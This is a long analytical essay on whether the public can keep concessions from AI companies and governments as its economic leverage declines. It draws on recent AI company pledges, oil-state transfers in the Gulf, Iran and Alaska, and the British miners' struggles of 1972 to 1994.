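On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and that no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". He vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, which explains why he preferred an accord to a law. Some of the companies had asked for more, and Reuters reported earlier that month that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety rules. The accord concerns the safety of AI systems and offers the public no income or ownership. Any signatory could leave it and face some bad publicity.

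Anthropic made a more specific promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the February 2026 version dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that a pause by one company does little good if less careful rivals carry on.

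If that is right, a sincere company would have dropped the pledge too, so the change is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives. It is stronger evidence about the pledge, which failed when rivals were close, just when a public would most want it kept. Anthropic wrote the pledge itself and could change it without anyone outside the company agreeing.

OpenAI's profit cap was closer to a promise of income. When the company took on investors in 2019, it announced that the first of them could earn at most 100 times their money, and that anything above the limit would go to its non-profit parent, whose mission was to benefit humanity. In May 2025 Sam Altman told staff in a letter that a cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate the most advanced AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. That October OpenAI replaced the capped arrangement with ordinary shares. The non-profit,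 now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

The trade gave the foundation a stake that is already worth a great deal, whereas under the cap it might have waited a long time for any money. But the cap would have paid most if AI took over much of the economy and made its owners very rich, which is when the public would need the money. The foundation kept formal control of the company after OpenAI consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there. Outsiders with legal powers therefore had a say in what OpenAI could take back, which was not true of Anthropic's pledge or the White House accord, though neither attorney general represented the people who might one day have received the money.

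Promises of basic income are vaguer still. Trammell and Ho list Elon Musk, the investor Vinod Khosla and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton among its supporters. Their endorsements don't commit them to paying for it, and only a government could provide it to everyone.

Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed a concession that would be harder to withdraw. Large companies would pay an annual tax in shares worth 2.5 per cent of their value into a fund for all adult Americans, who would receive both shares and cash. Altman argued that this would give everyone a reason to want the companies to succeed. If all the shares reached citizens and nobody sold, citizens would own about 22 per cent of the companies after ten years and 40 per cent after twenty. It would be hard to take back shares that citizens already held, but the government could still cancel future payments. A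 public that expected to lose its bargaining power within ten years would therefore do better to ask for 5 per cent a year, which would give it about 40 per cent by then.

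## What oil states show about living on transfers from a ruler

Altman's plan would give Americans an income from company shares as well as from wages. Some oil states have paid their citizens in a comparable way for decades, out of wealth that very few citizens worked to produce. They offer the longest record of how people fare when their ruler gives them money he did not need their work to earn.

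### A state that can do without taxes

The economist Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its present meaning in a 1970 study of Iran, using it for a state that receives large rents from abroad. A rent is income from controlling something scarce, such as an oil field, beyond the cost of producing it. Hazem Beblawi added, in *The Rentier State*, a 1987 book he edited with Giacomo Luciani, that the money has to go straight to the government and that "only a few are engaged in the generation of this rent", while everyone else helps to distribute it or spends it.

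Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, described how an oil state might stay undemocratic. A government that lives on oil can leave people untaxed, and untaxed people have less reason to ask how it spends the money. It can hire them and pay for their housing, which makes them less inclined to complain. It can make merchants and civic groups depend on its money, so nobody independent remains to organise an opposition. It can also spend more on soldiers and police.

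Spending on police works even if citizens are not content. They may want a say in government as much as anyone but be unable to get it. This matters for a public that lives on transfers, because a ruler takes much less risk in stopping the payments if it is the police, rather than the payments, that keep people quiet.

The idea that taxes lead to representation comes from the history of England and France, where kings had to bargain with the people they taxed. The political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, found little evidence of this link in the Middle East. Heavy taxes there had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but these had not grown into pressure for democracy.

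### Whether oil keeps autocrats in power

Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using oil exports as a share of a country's economy to predict how democratic it would be five years later. He allowed for income, religion, past government and a few other things. When oil exports were higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely countries differ), a country scored 0.49 points lower on a ten-point scale of democracy. A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower. Exports of food and other farm goods did not lower the score. Ross took this as support for the theory, because farming produces little rent and employs many people. The result also fits the idea that rulers have to listen to people whose work they need.

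Ross's evidence on how oil hinders democracy is weaker. Countries that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and allowing for this shrank the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent. Allowing for government consumption shrank it by 7 per cent, and for military spending by 6 per cent. The link between taxes and democracy also disappeared when Ross measured democracy two or three years after the taxes instead of one, possibly because people object to a new tax at once or not at all.

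A bigger problem is that oil states may differ from others in ways nobody has measured, such as how their monarchies began. Comparing each country only with itself over time can deal with this. Ross reports in a footnote that when he did so, oil no longer had a detectable effect.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used records going back to 1800 to compare democracy with resource income over time in each of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. When resource income was higher, democracy tended to be weaker in 8 countries and stronger in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no resource curse.

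Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected that most of it covered years when there was hardly any oil money. Before 1918, no country produced at least $100 of oil per person a year (in 2007 dollars). Only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also kept most of the rent until the 1970s, when governments nationalised oil fields or renegotiated their contracts. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

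Andersen and Ross also pointed out that a country's own history cannot show what oil did to it, just as one patient's recovery cannot show that a drug worked. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries moved much further. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of the producers, and at five times the rate when Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers.

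The estimated effect depends on the date chosen for the change. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the change is dated to 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984. Choosing the date after seeing the data can make a pattern look stronger than it is, though Andersen and Ross found a negative effect with every date they tried between 1982 and 1990. They admit they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause.

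Ross's 2012 book, *The Oil Curse*, also dates the harm from about 1980. Smith and Waldner suggest in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the curse may be limited to certain places as well as to that period, since oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

Despite this dispute, the studies support the narrower claim that oil, once governments controlled it, helped autocrats stay in power through a period when many others fell. They don't show that oil money turns democracies into autocracies.

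If a few foreign companies keep most of the profit from AI, most governments will resemble those of the oil countries in the 1950s, except that they will also lose taxes on wages. They would need their citizens less and have little to give them. The rentier theory applies better to the few countries where the AI companies are based, and to any others that manage to tax AI heavily.

### Rich citizens and poor ones

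*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and says that most of their citizens "live in abject poverty". The economic collapse that began in the 2010s pushed most Venezuelans into poverty, but the claim is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Some Saudis are poor, but most have free schooling and healthcare, and many have a secure state job. Oman was desperately poor in 1970 and is not now.

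*The Intelligence Curse* is more careful because it discusses a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource rents of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths in early childhood fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

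Eibl and Hertog argue that oil rulers pay for welfare when they fear revolt, and otherwise keep the money for a small circle. When Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, for example, he faced a rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar, backed by the neighbouring Marxist government. Two countries are too few to establish a rule, but Drago and Laine report in *The Intelligence Curse* that the explanation also fits most Gulf monarchies. They object, however, that rulers can revoke such concessions and that AI will help states detect threats early.

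Their own example of misery, the Democratic Republic of Congo, fits less well. The country has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion in the ground, but unmined minerals earn no rent for anyone, so they can't have freed the government from needing its citizens.

Drago and Laine also suggest that it would be a warning sign if government revenue started to look like an oil state's. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in Congo. By this measure Norway and Congo are nearly alike, though Norwegians are among the richest and freest people in the world. The measure shows how far a government could do without its citizens' work, but not how it will treat them.

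### What Gulf rulers took back

A ruler can take benefits away even from comfortable citizens. In September 2016, after a fall in oil prices, King Salman of Saudi Arabia cut ministers' pay by a fifth and ended many of the allowances that topped up civil servants' salaries. About two thirds of working Saudis had state jobs. Activists used social media to call for protests on 21 April 2017, and on 22 April the king restored the allowances. Officials said that the budget had improved, which was true, so the timing suggests but does not prove that the king feared protests.

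In January 2018 the Saudi government introduced a value-added tax of 5 per cent and, within days, a monthly cost-of-living allowance of 1,000 riyals ($267) for state employees. In 2020, when the pandemic brought oil prices down again, it ended the allowance and raised the tax to 15 per cent. If shops passed on the whole increase, a state employee's household that had spent 10,000 riyals a month on taxed goods would pay about 950 riyals more for the same goods, and would also lose the 1,000-riyal allowance.

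Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2021 that the higher tax rate was temporary and would last five years at most. The government did not cut the tax when the budget was in surplus in 2022, and the rate was still 15 per cent when the five years ran out in 2025. By contrast, the government had restored Saudis' allowances when its finances improved in 2017. One difference is that by 2022 the crown prince had jailed clerics, businessmen and other critics who might have led resistance. The government also wanted income from sources other than oil and had begun paying cash to poorer households, so fear may not be the whole explanation.

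Kuwaitis had more political influence than rentier theory predicts. Their elected National Assembly could question ministers and force them out, and its members often used this power to resist new taxes and cuts in benefits. On 10 May 2024 the emir, Sheikh Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved the assembly and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Earlier emirs had suspended the assembly in 1976 and 1986, for several years each time. Most citizens kept their income after losing their political influence, because the emir did not begin by cutting benefits. In 2025 the government enacted by decree a public borrowing law that had stalled in the assembly for years.

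Kuwait's government has also been revoking people's citizenship since 2024. Press counts of those affected passed 37,000 by the spring of 2025, in a country with about 1.5 million citizens. Most were women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage, and many had given up another nationality to do so. The government promised that these women would keep their social benefits, but they lost their political rights. A law that guarantees every citizen an income gives little security if the ruler can decide who is a citizen.

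### How Iran's payments shrank

Iran's government withdrew most of a cash payment to its citizens without announcing any cut. In December 2010 it sharply raised the prices of fuel and bread, which it had kept very low, and paid almost everyone 455,000 rials a month (about $45 at the official exchange rate) in compensation. The government deposited the first payments in people's bank accounts before prices rose, and there was little unrest, although the price of rationed petrol quadrupled.

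Iran's payment stayed at 455,000 rials for more than a decade. At 20 per cent inflation, a fixed sum keeps only 16 per cent of its value after ten years, and Iran's inflation was often higher. By 2021 the payment was worth less than $2 on the open currency market. In 2022 the government stopped subsidising imports of some staple foods and raised the payment to 3 or 4 million rials for most people, but inflation then began to reduce the value of the new payment. During protests over the collapse of the currency in January 2026, the government offered everyone a monthly credit of 10 million rials, worth about $7.

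Iranians did react to a sudden loss. When the government raised petrol prices overnight in November 2019, protests spread across the country, and the security forces killed hundreds of people. The government had promised to return the money to poorer households, but this time it had not paid them first. People lost more through ten years of inflation, but that loss was gradual, so there was no single day to prompt protests.

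### Whether people guard money they did not earn

Experiments have tested whether citizens demand less from a government that does not tax them. In a 2013 study, the political scientist Laura Paler led some residents of an Indonesian district to think of the local budget as their own taxes and others to think of it as a windfall. The first group was more willing to monitor the budget and act against officials who misused it. But in 2019, de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues reported that people in Ghana and Uganda demanded accountability about equally for taxes, oil revenue and foreign aid.

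If the Ghanaian and Ugandan results are the better guide, people who stop paying tax will still care where public money goes, and the danger lies more in their loss of power than in any loss of interest. Neither experiment is direct evidence about Saudis or Kuwaitis, who have lived with oil money all their lives and may hide criticism from pollsters. Public silence after a cut in transfers in the Gulf is poor evidence that people accepted it.

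### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has oil, but it also has free elections and independent courts. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain state revenues from oil and minerals into a Permanent Fund. Since 1982 the state has paid an equal yearly dividend to residents who meet conditions such as length of residence. According to Newsday (2025), supporters hoped the dividend would give Alaskans a personal interest in protecting the fund. The constitution protects the principal, but the state can spend the fund's earnings.

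State law contained a formula for the dividend. In 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money, and Alaskans received $1,022 each (Anchorage Daily News, *Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's veto of half of Permanent Fund dividend*). State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the law required the fund to provide nearly $1.4 billion (Bohrer 2017, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Walker's veto of PFD funds*).

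In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs because the state constitution forbids reserving revenue for a special purpose. The court held that the 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund, but not for how the legislature uses the fund's income. Alaskans thus learned, after 34 years of dividends, that the payment needed a new appropriation every year and that a governor could veto it.

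| Year | Dividend | What else was proposed or paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | $1,022 | About twice as much before the veto |
| 2022 | $3,284 | The total includes $650 of energy relief |
| 2023 | $1,312 | The governor proposed about $3,900 and House leaders $2,700 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | |
| 2026 | $1,200 | The total includes $200 of energy relief; a House budget would have paid about $1,500 |

The Juneau Empire's *This year's official Permanent Fund dividend* gives the figures for 2022 and 2023, and the Alaska Legislative Finance Division gives the House proposal for 2026. The Juneau Independent (2026) reported that the 2025 dividend of $1,000 was the lowest since 1982 after inflation. The state could afford the extra $200 in 2026 because the Iran war had raised oil prices.

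Voters responded in 2018 by electing Mike Dunleavy governor after he promised full dividends, but he could not get the legislature to keep paying them. Alaska abolished its personal income tax in 1980, and since 2018 it has used the fund's earnings to pay for public services as well as dividends. A larger dividend therefore means less money for schools and roads, or a new tax. Many legislators who voted for smaller dividends were also answering to voters.

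The Alaskan case is milder than the Gulf ones because people could sue, campaign and read the budget. Even so, the constitution protected only the fund's principal, which is still there, while the payout depends on each year's budget. Wielechowski wanted to write the old payout formula into the constitution, but the legislature would have to approve that before voters could, and it would be giving up its control over the money.

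### How far the comparison with automation holds

Gulf rulers have supported their citizens for half a century, though they could have spent far less on them without much loss of output. Foreigners do most of the private-sector work in the smaller Gulf states, and in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates they make up nearly nine tenths of the population. This conflicts with Leicht's thin-veneer view that rulers look after people only while they need those people's work.

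Rulers of oil states still needed citizens for other things. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that oil states use their money to keep elites and the military loyal. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia promised about $130 billion in new spending, including 60,000 jobs in the interior ministry, to buy citizens' loyalty and hire some of them to control the others. Bahrain's monarchy, which distrusts much of its Shia majority, recruits police from abroad instead. Drones and automated surveillance could let other rulers depend less on their own citizens for security, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, and the Gulf's record offers little evidence of how such rulers would behave.

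Gulf cities would stop working without migrant workers, yet these workers have almost no voice. Most depend on an employer for their right to stay, and recruiters can find others to take their place. After building workers at the contractor Arabtec went on strike in Dubai in 2013, the authorities deported dozens of people. In Emerson's terms, the ruler wants migrants' labour badly but can easily get it from other people. A public whose labour remains essential after most work is automated could be in the same position if each worker were easy to replace or expel.

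Iranian oil workers had more success. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) discusses work by the scholar Ehsani, according to whom foreign companies and Iran's political elites had long treated attempts to found independent unions as a communist threat. But the state could not quickly replace the workers' skills, and in the autumn of 1978 their strikes cut oil output by more than half and helped bring down the shah. A rentier state still depends on the workers who run its wells, which would not be true of an AI economy that could run and repair itself.

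Other differences favour the public. Oil income rises and falls with the world price, and all three Saudi and Alaskan cuts followed a collapse in prices. If AI made a country steadily richer, a ruler would have less need to make such cuts. Oil rents also provide the most per person in countries with few citizens, whereas AI might produce enough to support large populations.

Taxing AI could still create the problem that rentier theory describes. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on the use of AI models, which they want passed before governments lose the incentive to look after citizens. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people live on state support and pay little tax, redistribution could weaken the accountability that taxation has helped maintain. A country can't avoid this by leaving AI untaxed, because it would lose the wage taxes anyway and have nothing to hand out.

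Norway is the most hopeful precedent. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each citizen, and its democracy was already strong when it discovered oil. The economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, doubts that countries with weaker institutions could copy Norway. Today's established democracies would at least start from a similar position. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, and about 70 per cent of their government's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, so Norway does not show how a democracy would treat citizens who no longer fund it.

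## British coal miners, 1972 to 1994

Britain's governments needed coal miners far more than Gulf rulers need most of their citizens. In 1972 coal supplied about 60 per cent of the energy that power stations used, according to Hansard (1973), the official record of Parliament. The National Union of Mineworkers (NUM) won a national strike that year and another in 1974. Twenty years later almost every pit had closed. Historians can now read many of the private papers that ministers and officials wrote in between, so they can compare the threat the miners could pose with the government's view of it.

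The figures below come from parliamentary answers. The figures on pits are from Hansard (1981) and Hansard (1996), those on miners are from Hansard (1994), and those on electricity, which end in 1988, are from Hansard (1990).

| March | Pits | Miners | Coal's share of electricity over the next 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1974 | 259 | 242,500 | 60% |
| 1979 | 223 | 232,400 | 71% |
| 1984 | 170 | 181,100 | 39% |
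| 1985 | 169 | 171,400 | 72% |
| 1987 | 110 | 109,900 | 70% |
| 1990 | 73 | 65,400 | |
| 1992 | 50 | 43,700 | |
| 1994 | 17 | 11,000 | |

### Two victories and a plan

The strike of January 1972 was the first national coal strike since 1926. Miners picketed power stations and coke depots as well as pits, so coal already above ground could not reach the boilers. Vinen (2019), in *A War of Position?*, describes officials drafting documents by candlelight during the power cuts. The government gave way after seven weeks.

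In late 1973 Arab oil producers cut their exports, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled. The NUM banned overtime that November, and the prime minister, Edward Heath, put most of industry on a three-day week to save electricity. The miners walked out in February 1974, after 81 per cent voted to strike in a ballot. According to *The Official History of Privatisation, Vol. II*, pickets again targeted the coal stocks at power stations. Heath called an election over who governed Britain and lost office. The strike produced a pay offer of 35 per cent, according to the Guardian's *Declining industry* (2015).

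Some of the miners' leverage was luck. Oil was the main alternative to coal in power stations, and it had just become very expensive.

The new Labour government reviewed the coal industry's future with the mining unions and the National Coal Board, the state body that had run the pits since 1947. The energy secretary, Eric Varley, announced the result that June (Hansard, 1974). Under the Board's Plan for Coal, the government would invest about £600 million by 1985 in 42 million tons of new capacity to replace output lost from exhausted pits. Demand might reach 150 million tons a year by the mid-1980s. The government would also contribute to compensation for 39,000 men with pneumoconiosis, a lung disease caused by coal dust.

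Varley said that coal had a secure and even prosperous future if it stayed competitive. The final report that November, quoted in another volume of Hansard (1974), promised an "efficient competitive" industry an "assured long-term future". Both promises depended on coal's competitiveness, which the miners did not control, since the price of oil could fall.

The Plan was also unclear about closures. It assumed that the industry would lose 3 to 4 million tons of capacity a year. Alex Eadie, a Labour energy minister, later told Parliament that this meant capacity lost through exhaustion. A government briefing of May 1984 argued that the Board could only have reached that figure by closing uneconomic pits as well, and that the NUM had known this (Margaret Thatcher Foundation, *Plan for Coal*, 1984). When an MP asked Eadie in January 1975 to keep the last Lanarkshire pits open even if they were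 uneconomic, he replied that there would be closures because mining is an extractive industry (Hansard, 1975). He did not say whether a pit with coal left in it was safe from closure.

Governments of both parties kept the promise to invest. According to Hansard (1983), by September 1982 the Board had completed 16.5 million tonnes of new capacity and was building another 26.3 million, slightly more in total than promised in the Plan. But demand fell short of expectations, and Britain used 111 million tons in 1983. Output per miner had risen by 4.7 per cent over the whole decade, compared with the 4 per cent a year assumed in the Plan.

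In 1977 the government, the Board and the unions added a formal planning agreement. Hansard (1977) records that they would renew it annually, so a government could end it simply by not renewing it.

### Six weeks of endurance

While the Conservatives were in opposition, the Nationalised Industries Policy Group, led by the MP Nicholas Ridley, estimated how long the country could survive a strike in each public industry. Its *Ridley Report* (1977) put the limit at no time at all for electricity, gas, water and the health service, four weeks for the railways, six for coal and eight for the docks. Steel, schools and the post could stop for "a long time". Unions rarely see such direct estimates of their leverage.

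Ridley's group concluded that in the short run a government facing a strike in a vital industry had no choice but to "pay up". To change this, a confidential annex recommended that the government build up coal stocks, especially at power stations, plan for imports, and convert power stations to burn oil as well as coal. It also recommended finding non-union lorry drivers and creating a mobile police force to deal with pickets. The annex called cutting off strikers' money "by far the greatest deterrent". The Economist published part of the leaked report in May 1978, so the miners had almost six years' notice of these ideas.

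Vinen doubts the view, held by many of the miners' supporters, that the report was the plan that defeated them. He found little evidence that ministers consulted it once they were in power, and the party's headquarters had trouble finding a copy. Ridley had also expected the challenge within 18 months of an election, and had suggested picking a fight in an industry less vulnerable than coal. The report may resemble what happened in 1984 only because anyone who had studied the strikes of the 1970s would have drawn up a similar list.

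Margaret Thatcher's government was not ready for its first confrontation with the miners. In February 1981 news leaked that the Board planned to close some pits, and some miners walked out. In the year to March 1981, coal produced 82.3 per cent of the electricity generated by the board that ran the power stations of England and Wales (Hansard, 1982). The government retreated within a week. The Board dropped its closure plan and, according to a news account reprinted in the Macau Daily Times, ministers agreed to cut coal imports from 8 million to 5.5 million tonnes over the next year.

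### Six months of endurance

After this defeat, a committee of civil servants began to plan in detail for a strike. Some of their ideas were poor, such as the suggestion that people who ran narrow-gauge railways as a hobby might drive the coal trains.

Nigel Lawson, who became energy secretary in September 1981, sped up the delivery of coal to power stations. He put Walter Marshall in charge of the electricity board, partly because Marshall was willing to bear the high cost of storing coal. Another minister, Norman Tebbit, thought in December 1981 that stocks might reach 27 million tonnes without provoking the union. That was about five months of the Coal Board's deliveries to power stations at the mid-1970s rate. By 1984 planners thought the country could endure a strike of around six months.

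The miners helped to build these stocks. After 1981 the NUM's president, Joe Gormley, wanted the power stations to buy as much British coal as possible, because sales kept pits open. Lawson wanted the same thing so that the coal could be used to outlast a strike, an aim that Vinen assumes Gormley did not share. A concession that protected miners' jobs in 1981 reduced the harm they could do by striking in 1984.

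In the run-up to the strike, the government was also generous to railway workers, steelworkers and electricians, who might have helped the miners. In 1980 it had reduced the benefits that strikers' families could claim.

### Three ballots and a strike without one

Under the union's rules, a national strike needed 55 per cent of the vote. In January 1982, about 45 per cent of miners voted to strike over pay. Gormley, who was about to retire, had openly urged them not to. His successor, Arthur Scargill, held further ballots that October, over pay and closures, and in March 1983, over closures alone. About 39 per cent voted to strike each time. Vinen reports that in the first of these ballots, Scotland, Wales and part of the north voted in favour, and almost three quarters of miners in the Midlands voted against.

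The strike began in March 1984, after the Board moved to close Cortonwood colliery in Yorkshire without following the normal procedure. The Board said it wanted to close about 20 pits nationally. Scargill said the true plan was much bigger, and he was right. Vinen cites the record of a Downing Street meeting in September 1983, which shows that the Board's new chairman, Ian MacGregor, expected to close 75 pits and cut 55,000 jobs.

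The NUM's leaders did not hold a national ballot. Each area went on strike separately and sent pickets to the others. Miners in Nottinghamshire, where the pits were productive, held their own ballot. Nearly three quarters voted against striking, and most of the county's miners kept working. In 1985 they formed a separate union, the Union of Democratic Mineworkers.

Coal's share of electricity fell from 72 per cent to 39 per cent during the year of the strike. Power stations burned oil in place of much of the missing coal, as the official *Long Term Trends* notes, and there were no power cuts like those of 1972. The miners went back in March 1985 without an agreement. Thatcher's private secretary later wrote of "how near, on occasions, the Government came to disaster", and thought the result was open until miners began returning in larger numbers in the new year.

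### The right to a review

The government faced one of its most dangerous moments in the autumn of 1984, when NACODS, the union of pit deputies, voted by more than four to one to strike. Deputies were responsible for safety underground, and by law no pit could work without them, so a strike would have shut the Nottinghamshire pits too. In October NACODS settled for a promise that an independent body would review disputed closures.

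The Board had discussed closures with the unions under an agreed review procedure since before the Plan for Coal. In 1985 the Board and the unions modified the procedure to add a right to refer cases to outside reviewers, who could only advise. In 1986 a reviewer recommended keeping Bates colliery in Northumberland open, but the Board closed it.

On 13 October 1992 the Board, by then called British Coal, announced that it would stop production at 31 of its 50 pits. The Los Angeles Times' *Closing of British Coal Pits Unlawful, Court Rules* (1992) reported that this put 30,000 jobs at risk, more than half of the mining workforce. British Coal had consulted nobody. Six days later, after a public outcry, the government said that only ten pits would close for the time being and that consultants would examine the other 21.

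The unions went to court in *ex parte Vardy*. *Miners entitled to review before pit closures* (Tan, 1993) summarises the judgment. The 1946 law that nationalised the mines obliged the Board to consult the unions. The judges held that the 1985 agreement gave miners a legitimate expectation of independent scrutiny, and that British Coal had acted unlawfully by ignoring it. British Coal could not make a final decision on the ten pits until equivalent scrutiny had taken place.

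NACODS's promise thus proved enforceable eight years later, when the miners had almost no leverage left, but it secured only a hearing. The government told Parliament that the ruling covered 10 pits, not 31, and did not require those 10 to resume production during consultation. The Independent reported that British Coal had spent about £25 million on wages at the 10 pits since October, though only one of them was producing coal. Tan (1993) reported in *Declaration on colliery closures final* that when the unions went back to court in February to have the terms widened, the judge held that he had no power to widen them. British Coal had 50 pits in March 1993 and 17 a year later.

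### The pension guarantee

The government sold most of what remained of the industry in 1994. The Mineworkers' Pension Scheme already held a large fund for retired and former miners. The government also guaranteed their pensions in case the fund's investments did badly, in return for half of any surplus, as the Morning Star explains.

The investments did well. mallowstreet's *MPS trustees will ask minister for 100% of surplus* reports that by July 2024 the government had received £4.8 billion from the miners' scheme and another £3.1 billion from the separate scheme for the Board's staff. Pensions Expert cites a parliamentary committee's 2021 finding that the government had paid nothing in. The committee called the equal split arbitrary because ministers had imposed it without actuarial advice.

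The sums make the deal look worse for the miners than it was, because some of the surplus would not have existed without the state's guarantee. With the state covering losses, the trustees could choose riskier investments that paid more. Still, a fair price for the guarantee was probably well below half of the surplus.

In November 2024 the government of Keir Starmer, who had been one of the unions' barristers in the Vardy case, transferred a £1.5 billion reserve to members of the Mineworkers' Pension Scheme. The British Coal Staff Superannuation Scheme's *The investment reserve in the MPS is being transferred to its members* (2024) gives the resulting bonus as 32 per cent of their guaranteed pensions. But the bonus can be taken away. The trustees want the rules changed to prevent this, according to the Mineworkers' Pension Scheme's *Minister commits to detailed discussions with the Trustees*.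 Members of the staff scheme have already won that protection for their own bonus. The trustees also want all future surpluses to go to members. They were still negotiating in July 2026, according to the Mineworkers' Pension Scheme's *Trustees to work with government over summer on proposal details* (2026).

The guarantee has lasted better than anything else the miners were promised. It has held for more than thirty years, although its beneficiaries can no longer disrupt anything by striking. This may be partly because it has cost the government nothing. It may also be because former miners and their families still vote, and Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to review the surplus arrangement.

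### Did the miners see it coming?

Miners knew that their jobs were disappearing. According to Hansard (1991), 263 pits closed between 1964 and 1970, and the number of miners fell by about 219,000 between 1964 and 1971. These losses were larger than those in the ten years after 1984, but they happened without a national strike, when other work was fairly easy to find.

The decline in the miners' leverage was harder to see. By the time of the strike, the country could withstand a stoppage for about six months, up from about six weeks. But coal's share of electricity had risen from 60 per cent to 72 per cent in the preceding decade, so anyone who judged the miners' power by the country's reliance on coal would have thought it was growing.

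The government did not hide the coal stocks, which would have been difficult anyway. Some officials hoped that seeing them would deter a strike, and one suggested exaggerating their size. But nobody could tell how long the stocks would last, and the government itself was unsure of its strength until late. Lawson told Thatcher in January 1982 that there was very little prospect of totally defeating the NUM. In March 1983 her press secretary, Bernard Ingham, wrote that events had not yet challenged the impression that the miners were invincible. Since the people stockpiling the coal could misjudge the balance of power a year before the strike, the miners were hardly careless to misjudge it too.

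The ballots do not show what members believed, because a miner who expected his pit to close might still have voted against striking if he thought the strike would fail.

### Did redundancy payments buy them off?

From March 1984 the Board offered men under 50 a lump sum of £1,000 for every year they had worked. A man of 49 who had started at 16 would get £33,000, roughly four years' pay. Older men had a separate scheme. Most miners still went on strike within weeks of hearing about the offer, and they stayed out for months without wages.

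The payments mattered more before and after the strike than during it. MacGregor's predecessor, Norman Siddall, closed about 20 pits in a year without provoking a strike. After the defeat, the number of miners fell by 82,000 in three years. Each man who accepted the money made it harder for his workmates to keep their pit open, so the payments worsened the miners' collective-action problem as well as appealing to them individually.

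It is hard to call the men who took the money short-sighted, because nearly all of them would have lost their jobs by 1994 anyway. The workforce was also old. Varley said in 1974 that nearly 55 per cent of miners were between 40 and 60, so most of the men who could have demanded lasting protection that year would have retired, or been close to it, by 1994. Those with most to lose were boys who would have followed their fathers into the pits, and they had no jobs to give up for money.

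### Did the regions divide them?

Before 1984, pit closures fell mainly on Scotland, Wales and the north-east of England, according to a Department of Energy letter to Downing Street (Hunt, 1984). Miners in the Midlands had good reason to feel safe, like the drivers in the earlier example who would not strike alongside the translators.

Ministers encouraged this. In a note that Vinen quotes, Lawson wanted the industry to shrink more slowly in the Midlands, so that miners who opposed striking would carry more weight in ballots. He also negotiated to open a new coalfield at Belvoir in Leicestershire, against the wishes of many local Conservatives. But miners were divided before he made these plans. In 1977, under Labour, miners rejected local productivity bonuses in a national ballot, and Nottinghamshire and other areas introduced them anyway. The bonuses paid more where the coal was easier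 to dig. That year, Ridley's group hoped such schemes might lead people at each pit to want more independence.

Officials did not foresee how deep the split would go. A 1981 report by the planning committee assumed that an official strike would follow a ballot and that all miners would support it from the start. Government advisers wrote the same year that a second union was not a serious possibility, although Nottinghamshire miners had formed a breakaway union after the 1926 strike.

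Miners who kept working during the 1984–85 strike gained some time. Between March 1984 and March 1991 the number of miners fell by 64 per cent in England, 85 per cent in Wales and 89 per cent in Scotland. The English figure includes Yorkshire and the north-east, so the figure for Nottinghamshire alone would be lower. By February 1994 the fall in England had reached 93 per cent. The Union of Democratic Mineworkers went to court alongside the NUM in 1992.

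Of the four obstacles, this one probably hurt the miners most. The government estimated that if every miner had stopped work in March 1984, coal stocks would have run low around September. Coal mined in Nottinghamshire during the strike kept the power stations running well beyond that.

### Did they trust promises that could be withdrawn?

The concession of February 1981 looks like a clear case of miners failing to use their bargaining power. The government abandoned its list of pit closures, and miners went back to work without any new right to prevent closures. The Board then closed pits one at a time. By its own figures in Hansard (1984), it closed 23 pits in the three financial years up to March 1981 and 32 in the three that followed.

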